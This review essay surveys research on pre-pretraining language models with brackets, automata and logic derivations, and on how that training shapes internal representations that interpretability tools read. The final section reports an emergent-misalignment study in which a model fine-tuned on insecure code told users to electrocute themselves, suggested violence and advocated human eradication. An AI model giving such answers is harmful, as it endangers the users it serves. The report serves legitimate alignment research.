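Practice at copying can strengthen a model's induction heads without making the model better at other tasks. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short random lists, each followed by a copy, into ordinary training text. At 130 and 500 million parameters, this made induction heads appear in earlier layers. But the models did not get consistently better at learning from examples in the prompt, and at every size they predicted text worse than models trained on text alone. At 130 million parameters, perplexity was 25.8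 instead of 21.8. The lists replaced some of the text and continued through most of training, so a short phase of copying practice at the start might still help.

The induction circuit described above copies single tokens exactly, but models often use earlier text more loosely. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second type of induction head that copies whole words or meanings and helps with tasks such as translating a word. When they disabled the heads that copy single tokens, models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have repeated verbatim. Tests with random tokens detect only exact copying. Predicting the last word of a story, as some benchmarks require, may depend more on the heads that copy meanings, and no study has tested whether a first training phase without words affects those heads.

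*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the kind of retrieval matters. It compares the stack task with a queue task, which is identical except that each removal takes the oldest token instead of the newest. Adding A and B, removing one token and then adding C leaves A and C in the stack, but B and C in the queue.

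They trained models with 135 and 360 million parameters first on one of these tasks and then on 20 tokens of text per parameter, and finally fine-tuned them to answer questions that require several facts. Stack data raised the score on one set of questions by up to 3.9 points, although the models' loss on text was no better than the baseline's. The gains were on questions where each step needs the answer to the previous one, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. Questions that compare separate facts showed no consistent gain. Models trained on queue data had similar loss on text but answered worse than models that skipped the first phase.

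Both tasks involve finding and repeating earlier tokens, so general practice at retrieval cannot explain the difference. A queue always contains the most recent additions, so once the model finds the first of them, it can copy the rest in order. With a stack, it must work out which addition each removal cancels. The benefit may therefore come from learning to link pairs of events. That would fit the success of nested brackets in recall tests, but it does not explain k-Shuffle Dyck, where a model can predict the next bracket just as well without pairing brackets.

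The attention layers are probably the best place to look for what k-Shuffle Dyck teaches a model. Hu and colleagues found that models keep using the attention heads they formed on brackets after training on text. In *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), transferring only the attention layers from models trained on nested or crossing brackets worked at least as well as transferring the whole body of the network, although the later task was predicting a chemical property. To test whether the bracket heads carry the lasting part of the benefit, researchers could graft them into a fresh model, reset them to random values in the pretrained one, and then train on enough text for the baseline to form its own induction circuit.

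## Whether the benefit survives a fair comparison

Research on what models learn from brackets and automata assumes that this training has a lasting benefit. Two papers from 2026 question this. Stern and colleagues argue that earlier studies used weak baselines, and that using the same compute to train on text helps at least as much. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, repeated the bracket experiments in six languages and found that the result often depends on the random seed.

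### A better start for the baseline

Stern and colleagues first reproduced one of Lee and colleagues' automaton experiments, in which a 400-million-parameter model trains on automata and then on about 9 billion tokens of web text. They used the released code but had to guess some details, such as the number of layers. Training on automata first lowered perplexity by 5.4%, compared with 8.6% in the original experiment.

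They then changed how the embedding table starts. Embeddings begin as random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. The original code uses a standard deviation of 1 for the embeddings and 0.02 for the body of the network. Using 0.02 for the embeddings as well, which is the default in a popular implementation of the Llama architecture, lowered the baseline's perplexity by 9.0%. With this start, the automata made no measurable difference. If the original baseline is 100, the perplexities are:

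| Standard deviation of the starting embeddings | Baseline | Automata first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 94.6 |
| 0.02 | 91.0 | about 91 |

Starting with smaller embeddings therefore helped more than training on the automata did, and it took no extra compute. The researchers did not search again for the best amount of automaton data after making this change, so a different amount might still have helped. They did repeat the search in their later experiments.

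### Why the starting scale matters

Stern and colleagues do not explain why the scale makes such a difference, but one likely reason is the optimizer. Adam, the usual choice, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the weight's size. Lee and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0005 for web text in their 1.6-billion-parameter models. At that rate, an embedding value of 1 needs about 2,000 steps in the same direction to change by its own size, while a value of 0.02 needs about 40. Large embeddings may therefore stay close to their random starting values for much of training, especially for rare words, and words with related meanings would be slow to get similar embeddings.

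The scale also affects the layers above. Each layer adds its output to a running total, x, which starts as the token's embedding:

x_new = x + F(x / size(x))

Here F is the layer and size(x) is the typical size of the numbers in x. Because of the division, the size of the embeddings has little effect on the size of the layer's input or output. I roughly calculate that the first MLP layer's output in this model has a size of 0.3, which is modest compared with an embedding of size 1 but about 15 times the size of an embedding of size 0.02. With large embeddings, the token's random starting values therefore remain a large part of what later layers receive.

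This could also explain why automata helped in the original setup. The body first learned to work with large random embeddings for automaton tokens, and then received another set of large random embeddings for text. That preparation would help much less if the embeddings were small and adapted quickly. In an earlier control, random weights with the same mean and standard deviation as the trained ones gave almost none of the benefit. This fits the explanation, because adapting to large embeddings would depend on how the weights are arranged. Neither paper tests the explanation, so it remains a guess.

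No single initial scale is best for every model. For their other experiments, Stern and colleagues used NanoChat, a small open-source training program. It starts embeddings with a standard deviation of 1 but trains them on text at a learning rate of 0.3, so they can change by their own size in three or four steps. It also sets the last weights in each layer to zero, so the layers add nothing at first. This initialization worked best in NanoChat in the additive tests with the most text, but it did worse than the small embeddings in the Llama reproduction. A fair baseline therefore needs an initialization chosen for its own architecture.

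### A first phase on top of the text

The next experiments were additive comparisons that trained a 336-million-parameter model on 50 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens of text. The researchers tried three kinds of starting weights and several lengths for the first phase, and tuned the learning rates and batch sizes separately for each combination.

With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, comparable to the amount of language a person may learn from, both automata and k-Shuffle Dyck lowered the loss below that of the best baseline. With 1 billion tokens, the benefit disappeared under NanoChat's own initialization, which gave every method its lowest loss. It persisted under the two other initializations, including the one with small embeddings, which had removed the benefit in the Llama reproduction.

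The best settings help explain the change. With 50 million tokens of text, the best automaton phase had 500 million tokens, ten times as many as the text. With 1 billion tokens of text, the best bracket phase had only 5 million tokens, or about 20 steps, and its learning rate was more than 3,000 times lower than the rate for text. Such a phase barely changes the model, so the search had found an amount of bracket training that was harmless rather than useful.

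### A first phase in place of text

In the compute-matched comparisons, Stern and colleagues measured loss in bits per byte, which is the total loss in bits divided by the size of the text in bytes. Lower is better, and the measure does not depend on how a tokenizer divides the text.

Besides brackets and automata, Yamaguchi and colleagues tested a new kind of data called DeclRef, in which a document declares names and later refers to them. For example, a document might declare that "r" stands for "Q S T" and then declare several other names. When "r" appears again, the model should predict "Q S T". Some names stop being available when a section closes, like variables in a program. DeclRef gives the model direct practice at retrieval, the skill the researchers consider most useful.

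The first test made text scarce, allowing only 100 million tokens of unique text and 10¹⁸ operations. The baseline spent all its compute on repeated passes through that text, while the other models spent 1%, 5% or 10% of theirs on brackets, automata or DeclRef. All the other models finished with a higher loss than the baseline. This matters because the shortage of good text is the main practical argument for synthetic data, and here even repeated text was more useful.

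**When text is plentiful.** The second test used three computing budgets, with the best model size for each method. It added two first phases that use real documents, one on program code and the other on C4, a different collection of web pages. The table gives bits per byte on held-out text:

| First phase | 10¹⁸ operations | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9794 | 0.9234 | 0.8733 |
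| C4, 5% of compute | 0.9804 | 0.9238 | 0.8735 |
| Automata, 1% | 0.9803 | 0.9239 | 0.8751 |
| Automata, 5% | 0.9830 | 0.9272 | 0.8765 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck, 5% | 0.9828 | 0.9270 | 0.8763 |
| DeclRef, 5% | 0.9827 | 0.9265 | 0.8758 |
| Code, 5% | 0.9822 | 0.9270 | 0.8753 |

Neither code nor any synthetic source beat the baseline at any budget, but the differences are small and close to what the missing text alone would cause. Judging by how the baseline improves with compute, a text-only model with 5% less compute would score about 0.982, 0.926 and 0.876. The synthetic phases therefore seem to have done little to help or harm text prediction. For brackets at 5%, the best learning rate in the search was 1,000 times lower than the rate for text, which again suggests that the first phase was safest when it barely changed the model.

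In the third test, an 881-million-parameter model trained for much longer, on 50 billion tokens, or about 57 per parameter. Using automata or brackets for 1% of those tokens made no clear difference to the loss. It also didn't help on CORE, a set of 22 benchmarks on which guessing scores about zero. The baseline scored 26.3, the automaton model 26.4 and the bracket model 26.2, with standard deviations of up to 0.9.

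A few benchmark scores improved at the smallest budgets. With plentiful text and 10¹⁸ operations, DeclRef raised the CORE score from 8.8 to 10.8, but a first phase on C4 raised it to 10.6, so the gain does not require synthetic data. At the largest of the three budgets, the baseline had the highest score. Scores on some individual tasks improved while others got worse, with no clear pattern.

### What forgetting does and doesn't show

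Stern and colleagues suggest that pre-pretraining fails because the model loses what it learned. To test this, they gave the synthetic data and the text a shared vocabulary, so they could keep measuring the loss on automata, brackets and code during text training. On all three, the model improved during pre-pretraining and began to get worse as soon as text training started. When they instead made the same data 5% of every batch, the model continued to improve on it.

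They argue that if the useful biases had survived, the model would have kept at least some of its ability on the original data. One objection is that a model that no longer sees brackets will naturally give them less probability. They reply that the model's loss on code rose too, even though most tokens in code also occur in ordinary text, where the model keeps learning to predict them.

The inference is still weak, because a model can forget a task while still using the circuits it formed for it. Suppose training on text lowers the total probability a model assigns to brackets to one in a thousand, but the model still correctly identifies which brackets could come next. Its loss on brackets rises by about 10 bits per token, even though it has kept the useful part of what it learned. The same could happen on a smaller scale with code, which uses semicolons and indentation far more often than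 prose does.

The induction circuit that Fittschen and colleagues traced is a direct counterexample. Resetting the embeddings left the model unable to do its original task at all, but the circuit remained and still helped with the new text. The bracket heads that Hu and colleagues found in text-trained models also suggest that circuits can outlast the task.

The forgetting test may also exaggerate how quickly models forget, because the learning rate rose sharply when training switched to text. It went from 0.00003 to 0.03 for the bracket model and from 0.00006 to 0.03 for the automaton model. Text training could easily overwrite changes made at such low rates. In the main experiments of Lee and colleagues, the two rates differed by a factor of only two to five. The jump can't be the whole explanation, though, because the code model also forgot, and it was trained on a single schedule without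 one.

Mixing the data throughout training is the more informative experiment. If forgetting were the main problem, preventing it should have clearly improved the model's predictions of text. The loss on text did fall slightly compared with a separate first phase, but the drop was not significant for every source, and the researchers had not tuned these runs. The advantage may disappear without any forgetting, because the baseline learns the same useful skills from text soon enough, as it did with the induction circuit.

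### Seeds, tokenizers and languages

Riazhskykh and colleagues tested whether the saving that Hu and colleagues reported for brackets also occurs in other languages. They used models with 154, 308 and 481 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 tokenizers. They first trained each model for 500 steps on nested or crossing brackets with 64 or 128 types, then on about 655 million tokens of Albanian, Czech, Danish, Dutch, English or Finnish. They ran each setup with three seeds and measured how many tokens of text the first phase saved.

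The smallest models provide 24 combinations of language and brackets for each tokenizer:

| Tokenizer | Gain in all three runs | Mixed results | Loss in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemma | 5 | 14 | 5 |
| Expected if each run were a coin toss | 3 | 18 | 3 |

With the Llama tokenizer, brackets clearly helped more often than chance would predict, and nested brackets of 128 types helped in every run in all six languages. With the Gemma tokenizer, the results look much like chance. These comparisons with chance are only rough, because different bracket languages share the same baseline runs and so their results tend to agree. The larger models also gave mixed results.

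English gained consistently in seven of its eight combinations, compared with 13 of 40 for the other five languages together. This supports the original finding in English but makes it risky to generalize to other languages.

The difference between tokenizers may have little to do with how they handle text. The researchers write each bracket as a number, so with 128 bracket types, opening bracket 81 pairs with closing bracket 209. The Gemma tokenizer splits these numbers into digits. A model using it is therefore learning a harder and rather different language, because it must learn that the closing number is 128 more than the opening one, and a sequence of the same length contains fewer brackets.

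Riazhskykh and colleagues also compared the gains with more than 20 properties of the languages and found almost no relationship. They had expected crossing brackets to help most in languages whose sentences contain many crossing dependencies, but found no stable correlation. This is further evidence against the idea that brackets work by teaching a specific kind of grammar.

The researchers trained their models on only 0.7 to 2.6 tokens per parameter. They doubt that more training would change the order of the results, because the loss curves were stable over the last 3,000 steps. But their schedule lowers the learning rate towards the end, which flattens almost any model's loss curve. In tests by Stern and colleagues, the advantage of brackets disappeared between 100 million and 1 billion tokens of text.

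### Evidence on the other side

Lee and colleagues' revised paper does not discuss this criticism, but it adds further tests. Besides the control with matching weight statistics, they tried mimetic initialization, a formula that gives untrained attention layers some of the patterns seen in trained ones. With it, the 400-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 17.81, almost the same as the baseline's 17.83.

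These controls show that some simple changes to the starting weights cannot replace automata. They do not test smaller embeddings, the change that mattered in the reproduction. If that change also improved this baseline by 9.0%, its perplexity would be about 16.2, slightly better than the automaton model's 16.32. The two versions of the model are not identical, so this calculation only illustrates how much the missing control could matter.

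In Lee and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model, the improvement in perplexity lasted throughout training, and the number of tokens saved grew. This is good evidence that the benefit is more than a brief head start, but weaker evidence that it isn't due to a poor baseline, since poorly scaled initial weights could slow the baseline's learning for a long time.

The benchmark gains reported by Yamaguchi and colleagues are harder to attribute to unequal compute. Their models trained first on brackets were still more than a point ahead after 100 billion tokens of text. That first phase added only about 1% to the compute, and training on 1% more text would be very unlikely to produce such a lead.

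The problem with large embeddings probably doesn't explain it either. Yamaguchi and colleagues do not report their starting scale, but their models use the same table for the embeddings and the output layer. If that table started with a standard deviation of 1, an untrained 3-billion-parameter model would give tokens scores that typically differ by tens of points, and its first predictions would be confidently wrong, so they probably didn't start it that way.

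The baseline may still be weak in some other way. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, brackets raised the 1-billion-parameter model's score by 3.4 points when the text was C4. Going from 1 to 3 billion parameters without brackets raised it by 5.8 points. It would be surprising for 500 steps of brackets to give more than half the gain of tripling the model's size, unless the smaller baseline was learning poorly. The researchers used the same learning rate for models with and without brackets and did not tune it for each.

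Their control, an equally long first phase on text, does not rule this out. Lee and colleagues also found that a first phase on automata helped while one on text did not, but the advantage of automata disappeared in the reproduction when the embeddings started smaller.

### Which contradictions are real

The studies differ in ways that make some of their conflicts less serious than they look:

| Study | Main measures | Baseline | Starting weights | Longest run |
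|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Perplexity, reasoning tests | Text only, with the first phase extra | One main scheme, plus two controls | 3 billion parameters, 98 billion tokens |
| Riazhskykh and colleagues | Text tokens saved | Text only, with the first phase extra | Scale not varied | 0.9 billion parameters, 0.7 billion tokens |
| Stern and colleagues | Bits per byte, CORE, BLiMP | Text only, both additive and compute-matched | Three schemes | 0.9 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens |
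| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Ten benchmarks, BLiMP, retrieval | Text only, with the first phase extra | Scale not reported | 3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |

The additive gains with little text do not contradict the compute-matched results, because the two tests answer different questions.

The original automaton result and its reproduction both show that automata help when embeddings start large, but their interpretations of the gain differ. At 400 million parameters, the reproduction gives good reason to think that most or all of the gain depends on how the baseline is initialized. It is still unclear whether this holds at 3 billion parameters.

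The unstable results in six languages do not conflict with the steady gains that Yamaguchi and colleagues saw across three seeds. Their batches contained about 2.1 million tokens, compared with about 65,000 in the multilingual study, and larger batches make training less noisy. They also repeated only one setting, the one where brackets had helped a 3-billion-parameter model most.

Benchmark results from long training runs conflict. Yamaguchi and colleagues found gains at 1 billion parameters, while Stern and colleagues found none in a model of nearly the same size that trained on more than twice as much text. The choice of tests is unlikely to explain the difference, because six of the ten benchmarks in the first study, including HellaSwag, are also part of CORE. The 1% of text that the second study gave up is also unlikely to explain it.

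The two studies used different optimizers, text and tuning, and any of these could explain their different results. The text clearly matters, since Yamaguchi and colleagues found little or no gain on one of their own mixtures at 1 and 3 billion parameters. But tuning is the most likely cause, because in both architectures Stern and colleagues tested, the advantage shrank or disappeared once the baseline had a better start.

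## How early training changes the representations that researchers read

A first phase of training on brackets or automata could change how a model works inside, even if it doesn't lower the final loss. This matters for interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal numbers and is one of the few ways to check a model without relying on its answers.

### Directions and circuits

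A model's activations are the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. At each position in the text, they form a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in space. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. For example, the points for grammatical sentences may lie further along some direction than those for ungrammatical ones.

A linear probe tests for such a direction. It computes:

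score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is a direction that the probe learns from labelled examples, and b is a constant. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) applies such a probe to the last token of a sentence, where a high score means "grammatical". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simpler case, in which a probe recovers the second number in the list "2 1 7 5 10 5" from a network's summary of the list.

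Unlike a probe, which finds only what researchers have labelled, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few of them. Researchers then try to name a direction by looking at the texts that activate it.

A circuit is a group of components that compute something together, such as the induction circuit. Another well-studied circuit, in GPT-2 small, picks the right name in sentences about two people, so that after a sentence about Henry and Phil, "Henry gave a basket to" continues with "Phil". To show that a model uses a direction or circuit, researchers have to change it and check that the output changes.

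### Logic before language

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) examine in detail how a first phase changes a model's representations. Their data are formal derivations, which are proofs written one step at a time. They collected 247 inference schemata, or patterns of valid reasoning:

- 49 from propositional logic, which links whole statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if";
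- 77 from term logic, which covers claims such as "all A are B";
- 121 from first-order logic, which adds "for every x" and "for some x".

A program starts from a conclusion and works backwards. It picks a schema that would produce the conclusion, replaces the conclusion with the premises that the schema needs, and repeats this up to ten times. It then puts the steps in forward order and makes versions with different symbols. The model reads the premises, the goal and the steps so far, and learns to predict the next step.

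One published example has the premises "L and (not B or C)" and "A". The goal is "A and (if B then C)". Four steps do the work:

1. Take "not B or C" from the first premise.
2. Rewrite it as "if B then C".
3. Join it to the second premise, which gives "(if B then C) and A".
4. Swap the two halves.

The published derivation has ten steps, and the first six only rewrite the first premise in equivalent forms before returning to it, so the data are not good examples of efficient reasoning. But to predict a step, the model has to find the right earlier formula, copy most of it and change one part. Like the bracket data, this gives the model practice in retrieval, but with more complicated material.

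Cheng and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 2.6 billion tokens of derivations, gave it new embeddings, and then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. This second phase used roughly 400 tokens per parameter, far more than in the other studies of pre-pretraining. They compared the model with a from-scratch baseline and with two models that had different first phases of similar length. One of these phases mixed nested and crossing brackets, and the other mixed Set, Sort and Union.

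| First phase | Final perplexity | Accuracy on 17 tasks | Relative loss of accuracy after pruning 40% of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.183 | 77.3% | 24.7% |
| Set, Sort and Union | 11.088 | 76.8% | 31.6% |
| Brackets | 11.074 | 80.3% | 22.0% |
| Derivations | 11.074 | 87.4% | 14.4% |

The models differ mainly on 17 elementary tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or working out who received some apples. The logic model reached 80% on these tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the baseline. The best perplexity is only 1% below the baseline's, a difference of about 0.01 in loss, and all four models level off at around 80% on BLiMP.

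The ten-point lead in accuracy is less secure than it looks. Of 130 tasks, Cheng and colleagues kept only those on which at least one pre-pretrained model reached 80%, which excludes any task on which only the baseline did well. Two of the remaining tasks have six questions and one has a single question, which by itself would move the average by 5.9 points if every task counts equally. Each model also comes from only one full-length run, and scores can shift by several points during training, since the baseline must have reached 80% at some point before finishing at 77.3%. The evidence from word forms is stronger, because those two tasks have 344 questions and the logic model scored at least 5.5 points above the next-best model on them.

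The comparison between kinds of data is harder to interpret. The bracket phase used about 80 times as many tokens as Hu and colleagues had used, and they had found that too much bracket training does harm. The bracket and algorithm sequences were at most 128 tokens long, while the logic derivations could run to 2,048, so the logic model may have benefited from practice with long contexts as much as from logic.

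### Comparing the insides of models

To study the representations, Cheng and colleagues ran 15,000 web passages through each model and recorded the activations of the last token at every layer. They couldn't compare two layers number by number, because the same information may be in different places. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares how two layers arrange the same passages:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

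Kᵢⱼ measures how similar passages i and j are in one layer, after subtracting the average activations, and Lᵢⱼ does the same for the other layer. If both layers place two recipes close together and a legal contract far away, CKA is high, even if they use different neurons. A score of 1 means the two layers arrange the passages identically, apart from rotation and overall scale.

In every model, neighbouring layers came to form blocks with similar arrangements. The blocks were clearest in the logic model, and its middle layers differed more from the baseline's than the other two models' did. The pattern of blocks was almost the same across three seeds in shorter runs of 10 billion tokens. However, Cheng and colleagues do not report how much the middle layers differ between baselines with different seeds, so it is hard to say how unusual the logic model's middle layers are.

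They also measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that the activations make use of:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the total variation along direction i. If four directions have 25% each, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% and the others have 1% each, it is about 1.2. In all four models, the effective rank rose early in text training and later fell, and it fell furthest in the logic model. A related measure of the weights kept falling throughout the derivation phase but soon levelled off during the other two phases, though the derivation phase also used twice the learning rate.

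Cheng and colleagues describe the logic model's representations as compact, but this doesn't mean that they contain fewer concepts or are easier to read. If 100 directions vary equally, and one of them then grows until it varies 900 times as much as each of the others, the effective rank drops from 100 to about 2, but the other 99 directions still carry the same information.

Pruning, a more practical test, sets some of the weights to zero. The method used here, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input. A weight of 0.5 with an input of 0.1 scores 0.05, and a weight of 0.1 with an input of 2 scores 0.2, so Wanda removes the larger weight first. With about a third of its weights removed, the logic model was still as accurate on the 17 tasks as the unpruned baseline.

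Part of that result comes from starting higher, because a model that begins ten points ahead can lose ten points and still match. The relative losses in the table are a fairer comparison, and the logic model also does best on those, with the smallest rise in perplexity under pruning. Cheng and colleagues suggest that its compact representations make it easier to compress, but this is a correlation across four models, and no experiment varied the rank to test whether resistance to pruning changed with it.

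The lasting difference in representations also doesn't show that the model can still do logic. Cheng and colleagues didn't test it on derivations after the text stage, and Stern and colleagues' models began to get worse on their first-phase data as soon as text training started.

### Attention or MLP layers

Other studies tested which parts of the network carry the benefit:

| First phase | Parts that mattered most for ordinary text | Parts that mattered most for code |
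|---|---|---|
| Set, Sort or Union | MLP layers | Attention layers, or all layers if the code has comments |
| Automata | Attention layers | Attention layers |
| Crossing brackets | A subset of attention heads (the study tested only heads) | Not tested |
| English | The first layer and six attention heads | Not tested |

The first two rows conflict on ordinary text, and a difference in method can't explain it. Jiang and colleagues found that the best way to prepare a model for text was to keep the MLP layers and give the attention layers random weights. Lee and colleagues did almost the same thing, resetting the attention layers and keeping the rest, and found that it did the most damage.

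The data are one likely reason. Automaton sequences can be up to 2,048 tokens long, so training on them teaches the attention layers to find information over distances that also matter in web pages. The algorithmic sequences are much shorter and always have the same layout. Attention layers could easily learn patterns specific to that layout, which text training would have to undo. But attention layers trained on the same short sequences did help with Java, so this explanation needs a further assumption, perhaps that exact copying is more useful for predicting code than prose.

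Alternatively, the MLP layers may help with text because their weights have a better scale, not because of anything they learned about sorting or duplicates. In the small language test by Shinnick and colleagues, shuffled weights kept almost two-thirds of the gain. Nobody has shuffled only the MLP weights in the larger models, which would test this directly. The result for automata has a similar weakness. Stern and colleagues reproduced the gain, but it disappeared when they used smaller starting embeddings. The importance of the attention layers may also depend on the size of the starting embeddings.

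The common view that attention finds information while MLP layers store facts is therefore a poor guide to where a first training phase will have lasting effects.

### Similar loss, different internals

No published study appears to have trained probes or sparse autoencoders on models that differ only in whether they had pre-pretraining, so we can only infer what these results mean for oversight.

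These results suggest that models with similar loss can differ internally. The bracket and logic models finished with the same perplexity to three decimal places, but their layers were organized differently and they lost different amounts of accuracy when pruned. A map of one model's representations might therefore not fit another model, even if both have the same architecture, training text and loss.

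Researchers may also be able to predict where some circuits will form. Fittschen and colleagues' results on induction heads suggest this for models that had a first phase of training on English. If it holds in large models, a researcher could study a circuit in an early checkpoint, where there is less to confuse it with, and check the same heads later. So far the evidence comes from small models, and a first phase on brackets did not have this effect.

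The grammaticality probe would be a good first experiment. The four models in *Logic Before Language* have similar BLiMP scores, so training the probe on each layer of each model would show whether they represent grammar at the same depth. It could also show whether a lower effective rank makes grammaticality easier to probe.

### Testing tools on models with known rules

Interpretability tools are hard to evaluate on ordinary language models because nobody knows what the tools should find. If researchers write the rule that generates the training data, they can work out what a good predictor should represent and then check whether a tool finds it.

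The clearest example is work on belief states. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) use data from hidden Markov models. These are simple machines that move between hidden states and emit a token with each move. One of them repeats a cycle of three tokens: a 0, a 1, and then a random 0 or 1. Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know which stage comes next. Their belief state is the probability of each stage, and they update it after every token x:

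new P(s′) = Σ P(s) · P(x, s′ | s) / P(x)

The sum runs over the possible old stages s, and P(x, s′ | s) is the chance that a machine at stage s emits x and moves to stage s′. Suppose all three stages are equally likely and the first token is a 1. The machine can't have been at the "0" stage. It could have been at the "1" stage, which contributes 1/3, or at the random stage, which produces a 1 half the time and so contributes 1/6. Dividing each contribution by their total, 1/2, gives a 2/3 chance that the random token is next and a 1/3 chance that the 0 is.

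| Tokens seen | 0 is due | 1 is due | Random token is due | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Three of the four rows have the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after. Training scores only the next-token prediction, and a transformer can reread the whole sequence at every step, so it might not represent these three beliefs differently.

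Three probabilities that add up to one correspond to a point in a triangle, so the theory predicts how the points should be arranged before anyone looks inside the model. For one process, called Mess3, the predicted points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on this process and used linear regression to look for the fractal in its activations, which have 64 numbers per position. They found a plane in which the activations reproduced it. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

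In Mess3, the belief state and the next-token probabilities contain the same information, so the fractal could simply reflect the model's forecasts. A second process gives better evidence because many of its 36 belief states lead to the same next-token forecast. It emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 only if the first two differ. Distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between activations, while distances between next-token forecasts explained only 31%. The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers, so someone who looked only at the final layer would have missed it. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that belief states also appear in recurrent networks.

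More recently, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six open models trained on ordinary data. They prompted the models with long sequences of two or three letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. After several thousand letters, the models predicted well and linear probes recovered the belief states. Probes on the best layer explained 83 to 99% of the variation, depending on the model and process. Writing the correct belief into that part of the activations left predictions about as good as before, while writing in an unrelated belief made them much worse. So the models seem to use this information, although some results were weaker in the smallest one.

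In most cases, a simple readout from an intermediate layer also predicted the next letter better than the model's own output did. If this holds for other tasks, behavioural tests alone could underestimate what a model computes internally. This inference rests on artificial sequences, but it is one of the better arguments for reading activations directly.

Formal languages can also expose weaknesses in interpretability tools, because researchers know the languages' rules. Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained sparse autoencoders on models of nested brackets and other formal languages. They often found dictionary entries that people could interpret, but some entries that tracked a feature of the input had no causal effect on the model's computation. The results also depended heavily on the training settings. An auditor who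 relied only on the entries' labels could be monitoring an entry that the model doesn't use.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) shows how much harder the problem is with ordinary text. Levinson first built a search method that recovered all five hidden components of a small artificial process without labels, explaining 61% of the variation on average. He then applied it to Google's Gemma-2-9B and found 13 candidate groups of dictionary entries. Five passed his main test, meaning that the group as a whole predicted the next token better than its best single entry. Only one of the five also did well when he used it to steer the model's output. It seems to represent grammatical person, but its steering score of 0.42 is not far above the 0.36 that a randomly assembled group achieved. Levinson treats the findings as preliminary because he had no true labels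 for the text.

Pre-pretraining could provide a useful middle case, although nobody seems to have used it this way. After a first phase on k-Shuffle Dyck, researchers know that a good predictor needs the number of open brackets of each type. They could check that a probe or sparse autoencoder finds these counts, then follow the same directions through text training to see whether they vanish, survive unused or take on a new role. Missing the counts would make a tool hard to trust on English, though finding them wouldn't guarantee success there because text has far more hidden variables. Researchers could also know the rule without knowing how the model follows it, as with the two sorting algorithms in very small transformers.

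## Behavioural traits carried by code and number sequences

Knowing how a model represents brackets or belief states doesn't reveal how it will treat its users. Nobody seems to have published a test of honesty, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal or goal-seeking in models first trained on data without words. The 14 appendices of Jiang and colleagues, for example, cover topics such as weight decay and vocabulary size, but none of these behaviours. Lee and colleagues have an appendix on "alignment", but they mean the match between automata and text, where training a model on only one can improve its predictions of the other.

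The closest experiment uses an artificial language. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts as random walks through a network of "steps", writing each step as a short string from a small grammar. The model must answer with certain steps from the walk. Each task has two acceptable answers, such as the last step or the first. The researchers call one "aligned" and the other "misaligned", although neither is better.

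They trained a model the size of GPT-2 small from random weights on these data, then fine-tuned it to give the aligned answer everywhere. They then fine-tuned it to give the misaligned answer to one task in one domain, and measured how much the share of misaligned answers rose in other domains. For the hardest task, it rose by about 7 percentage points when misaligned answers had made up 32.5% of the original training data, and by about 15 points when they had made up all of it. For the easiest task, it rose by 15 to 18 points regardless of that proportion.

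So early training data without words can affect how far a later habit spreads. But that data contained the habit itself, and the model never trained on ordinary text. An arbitrary choice between two strings is also very different from a choice between honesty and deceit. All the other evidence comes from models that know a human language.

### Fine-tuning on insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered what they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each followed by code with a security flaw. For example, an answer might paste a visitor's input straight into a database command, which lets an attacker run commands of their own. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute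 themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated human eradication.

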